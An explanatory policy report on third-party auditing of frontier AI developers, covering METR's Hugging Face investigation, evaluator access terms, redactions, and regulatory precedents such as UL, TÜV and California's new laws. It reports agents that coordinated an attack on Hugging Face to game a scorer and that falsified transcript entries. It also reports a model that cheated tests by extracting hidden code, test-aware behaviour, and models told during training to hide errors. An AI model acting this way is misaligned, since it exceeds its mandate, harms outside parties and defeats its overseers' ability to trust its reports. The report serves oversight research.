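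About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as are an estimated 30–40% of the tasks in ExploitGym. They looked for a way to trick the automated scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was running no such check. In their recorded reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did.

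About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit limited to the company's public products would have missed it.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. It made errors that METR missed for some time, and in one case it played down a plainly deceptive act in its summary. METR did not catch it lying but isn't confident that it would have. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified. Every falsification METR found was a small experiment, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders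 in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

The finding about the volume of messages is firmer than the one about the agents' motives, because it rests on a nearly complete record that METR tested. The finding about motives relies on an AI model's classification, which METR did not have time to inspect closely. METR discovered the falsified entries only on its third visit. The investigation might well have ended after the second visit, and the report would then have lacked one of its three main findings.

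The investigation also did not establish why the model behaved as it did or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. A government would want to know both before restoring support to a developer. The Decoder reports that METR has said a full inquiry into such questions could take weeks or months.

### Why a score is hard to interpret

Under OpenAI's guidance, how an evaluation should be run depends on the claim it is meant to support. If the claim is about what a system can do, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic setup. A comparison between systems requires the same conditions for each, even if those conditions hold some of them back. A claim about safeguards requires testing them against an attack as strong as the expected attacker could mount. The guidance leaves open how to test for misaligned behaviour.

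The setup of an evaluation can greatly change its result. A modern system works through a "harness", software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never in another. The token budget matters too. In UK AISI's cyber tests, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says such a score is a lower bound. Even a low success rate may be dangerous if an attacker has the resources to keep trying.

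These recommendations tend to make a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so they are not obviously self-serving. But OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models through at least Codex, its own coding product. An evaluator that used only the developer's preferred tools would give up some of the independence that justified hiring it.

A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests it was not deliberately underperforming. However, 52% of its chains of thought in that condition showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. This result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it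 did not suspect a test.

Tests can also differ from real use in more ordinary ways. A hacking competition may measure skill at puzzles better than skill at attacking a company. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do without them, and OpenAI (2026) points out that the results do not show how the public version ordinarily behaves. Such tests also carry risks, as OpenAI noted in August when it disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

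Cheating on the tests can make the score depend on a rule about how to count it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
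|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Under the first rule, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the last, it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer, rather than on these figures.

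### What a certificate could claim

Suppose a government required extra protections for any system with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but would need the protections under either of the others. Whoever wrote the standard would have to choose a rule in advance. Neither extreme is clearly right, because a model that looks up the answer has not done the task, but extracting hidden code is a skill that would worry a government concerned about hacking.

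A certificate could allow a third verdict, "not established". This would be more honest, but the government would still have to decide whether the developer gets its money. If it counts inconclusive results as passes, more unsafe developers pass, and if it counts them as failures, some safe developers fail because the test is weak. If 30% of results are inconclusive regardless of how safe the developer is, either choice cuts the gap between safe and unsafe developers' chances of passing by 30%, which weakens the incentive to be safe.

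Behaviour is also hard to certify because models may learn to hide misconduct. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they may have learned to avoid detection. A certificate that rewarded low rates of observed misbehaviour could not distinguish safe models from those that hide their faults.

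Defenders of auditing can reply that much of an audit does not depend on such scores. An auditor can establish from records and interviews whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who can reach its model weights, and whether managers overruled a warning. If a rule requires developers to protect their models against theft, an auditor can partly check compliance by trying to break in. METR was reassured about GPT-5.6 Sol partly by such practices, since OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, told METR about incidents, and refrained from training on the chain of thought, which might have taught the model to conceal its intentions.

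This is a good but limited reason to tie public support to practices before tying it to capability scores. It is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a monitoring system exists than to confirm that it would catch a model trying to evade it. METR says traditional pre-release tests cannot validate the second, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The days before the Hugging Face attack show the risk of relying on procedure. OpenAI told METR that unusual agent activity caused an outage on 4 July and that it opened a security investigation the next day. It paused a number of evaluations, replaced the affected software with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, agents were passing each other messages again. An auditor could have confirmed from the records that OpenAI had investigated, made repairs and authorised the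 restart, but this would not have prevented the attack.

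## What evaluators may see, and what they may publish

METR could count the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI handed over the records. An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer shows it, and the developer also controls how much the evaluator can tell the public.

### What each kind of access adds

Evaluators can send requests to a public product and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. This can prove that a system does something dangerous but rarely explains why. Apollo Research argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous evaluations should also look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour.

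Black-box tests may also cover the wrong version. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives GPT-4 as an early example. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it could not reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training of the kind a determined user might add).

Unreleased models matter because developers use them long before releasing them, if they release them at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's research sped up in 2026 largely with the help of unreleased internal models, three of which finished training between July and October. Earlier that year, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read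 the models' raw chains of thought and learned how the companies used and monitored AI internally, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

Training records can show where a behaviour came from. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might catch it hiding an error but could not check whether training had rewarded that behaviour.

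A company may express different levels of confidence in its internal and public documents. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although the public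 sentence wasn't false, anyone who read it alone would have been too confident that the pace had not doubled.

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for, and their messages to each other may be franker than a report because they aren't written for an auditor. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In 2026 it also drew on informal polls over Slack, the company's messaging system. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is weak evidence of the real gain because people were judging their own work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

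### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Customer data is a separate problem because customers have not agreed to let an evaluator read it. Legal privilege protects a company's exchanges with its lawyers, and showing them to an outsider can forfeit that protection in court. Losing privilege is a serious concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, as ITPro reports.

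Trade secrets cause the most trouble for evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes other precautions that companies and evaluators discussed, such as having a developer's employees watch evaluators work, or barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

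A company can keep customer data from an evaluator without hiding much about its models. Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety evidence. For example, if a developer has found a way to make its AI improve faster, rivals would like to copy the method, but an evaluator needs to know about it to judge how soon the risks will grow.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines cryptographic and hardware methods that might let an evaluator run a private test on a private model. Even if these methods work, they would not help with interviews or reading internal messages.

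### From pledges to signed terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

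Two people familiar with the negotiations, however, told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged information and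 model architecture among the grounds for redaction. According to NDTV, METR may not see any of the three.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

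OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with a different task for each of its four assessors. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Within that run and the agreed access, it can set its own priorities. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring. However, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

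Goodfire's analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The analysis is probably useful, but it is closer to lending OpenAI expertise than to checking OpenAI's claims.

Apollo Research set out its conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both with METR's conditions at Anthropic.

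| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Selected models, training checkpoints, code, data and results | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Cannot see | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and dates, or that OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Anything OpenAI has not approved; Transluce can ask for more |
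| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Publication | No veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
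| If they disagree | METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee, and say publicly if restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms for METR are considerably broader, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, which gives it less freedom than Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI. Amodei's pledge therefore holds for METR, apart from the redactions, but not yet for SecureBio. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights with new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with it.

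Transluce's restriction on internal-only models could matter a great deal. If such a model showed the behaviour that METR found in the Hugging Face attackers, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public.

### What critics say OpenAI left out

Critics focused on Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's Slack. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI created voluntarily, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

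OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the programme gives deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about Altman's wording. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it plans a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI's point about standards is also fair, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) made the same point in September. But Anthropic gave METR more access even without a standard.

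Whether narrow access is enough depends on the question. Apollo may be able to use a training run's data and results to tell whether that run rewarded subversion. It will also assess a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo sees only certain models over certain dates, it can support that claim only for those models and dates, and it would miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

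### How much redaction can remove

Neither embedded programme had much of a record by the end of November 2026, and Transluce's pilot will not end before January. The best evidence of how redaction works is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November. Anthropic says this work began before its embedded programme and is separate from it.

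METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low.

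METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk METR was worried about.

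That argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. They also cannot repeat METR's reasoning, which matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers do have a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. If METR had not been allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, its report would have looked better supported than it was.

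A government deciding whether to support a developer would need more than the public version of the report. It could ask for the full report on condition that its staff kept it confidential. Under the OpenAI pilot, Transluce sends its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps OpenAI govern itself, but it doesn't let an outside funder check the findings.

### Employees as a source of evidence

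On 8 October three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

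Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including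 continued work with third-party evaluators.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three employees did, and the employees' accounts are their own versions of events. But the dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Someone at OpenAI who has seen a problem now knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, and that he says nobody told him which conversation broke the rules. If an evaluator interviews employees and hears nothing alarming, it cannot tell whether they have no concerns or are afraid to raise them.

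Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee approaches it without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager therefore cannot do so confidentially through Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

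Attestation is defensible, since employees can be mistaken and a company should have a chance to correct them. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the evidence against itself. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would protect witnesses better, though a careful evaluator would still look for records to support what they said.

### The comparison with bank examiners

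Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, which know their own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is legal power. In the United States, federal examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it or remove its managers. A bank can also show its examiners legally privileged documents without giving up the privilege. METR has none of these powers and is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

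METR's one advantage over American bank examiners is that it can publish its findings, while theirs are generally confidential by law. Publicity is METR's main way of putting pressure on a developer, so redactions weaken it more than they would a bank examiner, whose agency can act on what it has seen without publishing it.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and points out that large banks get teams of examiners and rotating staff. Anthropic's precautions against leaks may also limit outside scrutiny of the team's work. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

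Research on bank supervision gives some support both for supervisors working closely with banks and for keeping their distance. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. But after the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

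Supervisors may be lenient with a bank even if they don't hope to work there. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examine in turn. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The paper attributed much of the difference to how much weight each gave to the local economy, and found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted to work for banks. METR has a comparable reason for leniency because it wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in, a concern bank examiners don't have. It admitted that this concern had influenced its Hugging Face report.

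## Who sets the standards and licenses the evaluators

METR negotiated with Anthropic to work inside the company. No public authority had judged whether METR was competent, and no agreed standard specified what it had to check. A government that ties support to an evaluator's verdict would have to decide beforehand which evaluators are competent and what they must check, because a developer that loses money over a bad result will dispute both the evaluator's competence and the standard it used.

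### Three separate jobs

Independent evaluation requires someone to write the standards, evaluators to apply them, and a body to approve the evaluators. In American financial reporting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts, private firms audit the accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers and inspects those firms. In European product testing, standards bodies publish the requirements, competing laboratories and certifiers test against them, and a single accreditation body in each country checks the testers. EU law bars the accreditation body from making a profit or competing with the laboratories and certifiers.

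If a tester wrote its own standard, it could favour the tests it sells or make the standard easy to attract customers. If testers approved themselves, nobody could remove a bad one. A shared standard also gives companies less to gain from shopping around for a lenient tester.

The separation is rarely complete. The Oversight Board, for example, also writes the rules for how auditors work. Separation has a drawback too, since people who never run tests learn late about what goes wrong in them. This drawback is serious in frontier AI, where the few people who know how to evaluate a model are also the obvious people to write the standards.

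### Private testing that the law came to rely on

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with fire insurers, who hired an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the electrical displays at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he opened a small laboratory with their backing. Insurers wanted to know which products caused fires because they paid for the damage. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its label on the ones that passed. City electrical inspectors also came to look for the label.

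Federal law followed much later. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency required employers to use approved electrical equipment. Its early rules named only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. In 1988, after a competitor sued, OSHA began to recognize any laboratory that met published criteria, under a programme of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories.

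Under this programme, OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, for five years at a time, and audits its work. OSHA seldom writes those standards and does not test products itself. A laboratory recognised for power tools needs separate recognition to approve medical equipment. Each laboratory must be independent of manufacturers and must keep inspecting factories to check that later products match the one it tested.

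Recognizing evaluators for one kind of test at a time and continuing checks after certification would both carry over to AI, but the history is less encouraging. UL had been testing for more than 70 years before OSHA relied on it, and insurers paid for its early work because fires were frequent enough to cost them money. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

### Inspection by the owners

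After a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, Germany, in 1865, boiler owners in Baden formed an association that employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers. Other regions copied it, and German states came to accept the associations' inspections in place of visits by officials. The associations later took on lifts, vehicles and other machinery, and became the TÜV organisations, whose name stands for "technical inspection association".

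The association employed the engineers, so an owner who disliked a finding could not dismiss the engineer who made it. Members also had reason to want each other's boilers inspected strictly, since another explosion could bring tighter state control on all of them.

Frontier developers have a similar common interest, because a disaster at one could turn the public against the rest. But there are only a few of them, so an association that lost one would lose much of its income and influence. The engineers also had an easier job because they could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure above its working level and see whether it held. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system.

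### What the inspectors of PIP did not check

TÜV Rheinland, one of the TÜV companies, was at the centre of a European scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell the implants in the EU, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", a private organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. Manufacturers choose their notified body, and approval from one lets them sell throughout the EU. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which examined the implant's design and PIP's quality control system.

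PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the switch. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply with the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year, but a Paris appeal court found TÜV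 Rheinland negligent in 2021.

Under the European court's interpretation of the rules, an inspector could follow the required procedure for a decade and miss the fraud, so much of the fault lay in the rules for inspectors. The EU has since required surprise audits of device makers at least once every five years, along with tests of samples. An AI standard would repeat the mistake if it covered only what developers must do. It would also need to specify when the evaluator must arrive unannounced, which records the evaluator must read, and how the evaluator confirms that the model tested is the one in use.

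### Markets for private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a regulatory market for AI in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would work out the detailed requirements and compete on cost and quality. They might also be able to fine developers or revoke their licences.

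In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, private regulators write the detailed standards and apply them, while the government sets the required outcomes and licenses the regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better and cheaper tests than a government agency would. But developers may choose the regulator that demands the least of them, so the scheme relies on the government to notice and withdraw that regulator's licence.

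*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own published standards for security and safety. A developer that opted in would undergo a yearly audit and, in return, receive protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could revoke this protection if the developer broke the rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a private body that ignored violations.

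Ball wants several licensed bodies partly so that they can specialise, perhaps in open-weight models or robotics. He also wants them to examine whole companies, because companies change their models almost weekly.

Protection from lawsuits is a form of public support, so Ball's scheme is itself an example of conditionality. A developer that expects few lawsuits has little reason to join, and one that finds the standard too strict can leave or look for another certifier. To prevent developers from switching to a more lenient certifier, the commission would need to compare the certifiers' standards closely, which would take much of the expertise that private governance was supposed to supply.

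### Paying regulators to look

A licensed regulator may still save money by checking less thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how a government could pay private regulators to do better. It adds a population of regulators to Han and colleagues' model of a race in which unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, while a regulator that does not invest catches nobody. Developers see this choice before they act. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some safe only when the regulator has invested. In the main example, a developer that is caught has to slow to half the safe speed. Over time, both regulators and developers copy whoever is doing better.

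The government cannot tell directly which regulators have invested. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. Alternatively, it could pay every regulator and take the money back from any that let an unsafe developer through, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With a payment of 1.2, their formulas give a regulator the following payoffs:

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator does not | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator does not |
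|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails when developers respond to the regulator. A regulator that invests in good tests deters developers from misbehaving, so it catches nobody, collects no bounty, and loses its investment of 1. A larger bounty therefore makes no difference. In the simulations, regulators learn to stop investing, and developers act as if there were no regulators.

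The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence. A regulator that invests in good tests keeps its payment of 1.2 when developers behave, while one that does not invest loses the payment when they misbehave. Any payment above 1, the extra cost of good tests, is then enough to make investing worthwhile.

The top row of the table shows a remaining weakness. If developers are safe whatever happens, a lazy regulator earns more than a diligent one, so regulators become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. If developers are always unsafe, a regulator also earns less by investing, because it is likely to miss an unsafe developer and lose its money. By the same formula, investing would be worthwhile in that case only if the payment exceeded about 2.8. This is why some regulators in the simulations don't invest even where safety matters most, though many do.

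Some of this inconsistency is useful in the model. Bova and colleagues also simulate a government agency that tests every developer with the same 60% detection rate. It deters more unsafe behaviour than the market does, but it also keeps punishing developers when the risk is low and speed is worth having. Private regulators tend to give up in those cases, which limits the harm from over-regulation. This advantage shrinks if a disaster would mainly hurt the public, because over-regulation then matters less than the harm it prevents. In the model, a government that could match the private regulators' skill therefore has a good reason to test for catastrophic risks itself.

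The vigilant incentive also assumes that the government finds out whenever a regulator misses something. Suppose it finds out only a fraction m of the time. (This extension is not in the paper.) When developers respond to the regulator, one that does not invest keeps its payment g with probability 1 − m, so investing pays only if

g − 1 > g(1 − m), or g > 1/m

If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment has to exceed four times the extra cost of good tests. If the government could not check for itself, no payment would be large enough to make the scheme work. Even if private evaluators did most of the testing, governments would therefore still need bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, which could re-examine a sample of the systems those evaluators had passed.

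Bova and colleagues warn that reputation can act as a hidden bounty. If evaluators win future work mainly by exposing unsafe developers, a firm whose careful work deters unsafe behavior gets little credit. Their model assigns each developer a regulator, so it leaves out the important problem of developers shopping around for one.

### What California enacted

California turned part of this thinking into law on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored SB 813.

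SB 813 would originally have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Certification would have given developers some legal protection, and the bodies would have withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. By June 2026 the bill instead provided for a seven-member commission that would write two standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI.

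The final law omits the commission and the two standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an organisation must show to become an IVO. It must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the developer's control. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and these must take account of false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

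Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards. The governor's expert group was due to report in November 2026, more than a year before the agency's deadline. A designated IVO must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

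No developer has to hire an IVO, and designation is not an endorsement of any AI system the IVO examines. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that this approach keeps up with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law". He has a point, given how quickly AI benchmarks go out of date. But two IVOs could examine the same AI model by different methods and reach different verdicts, with no state standard for deciding which was right.

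AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work but covers a narrower kind of work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. A test of how well a model can write malware would probably fall outside that definition unless it was part of such an audit.

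Registration requires no examination. An auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The rules for audits are more demanding. The auditor must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist, use a team that is collectively competent, and tell the client what it could not examine. It may not audit its own work, and it must keep its evidence for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

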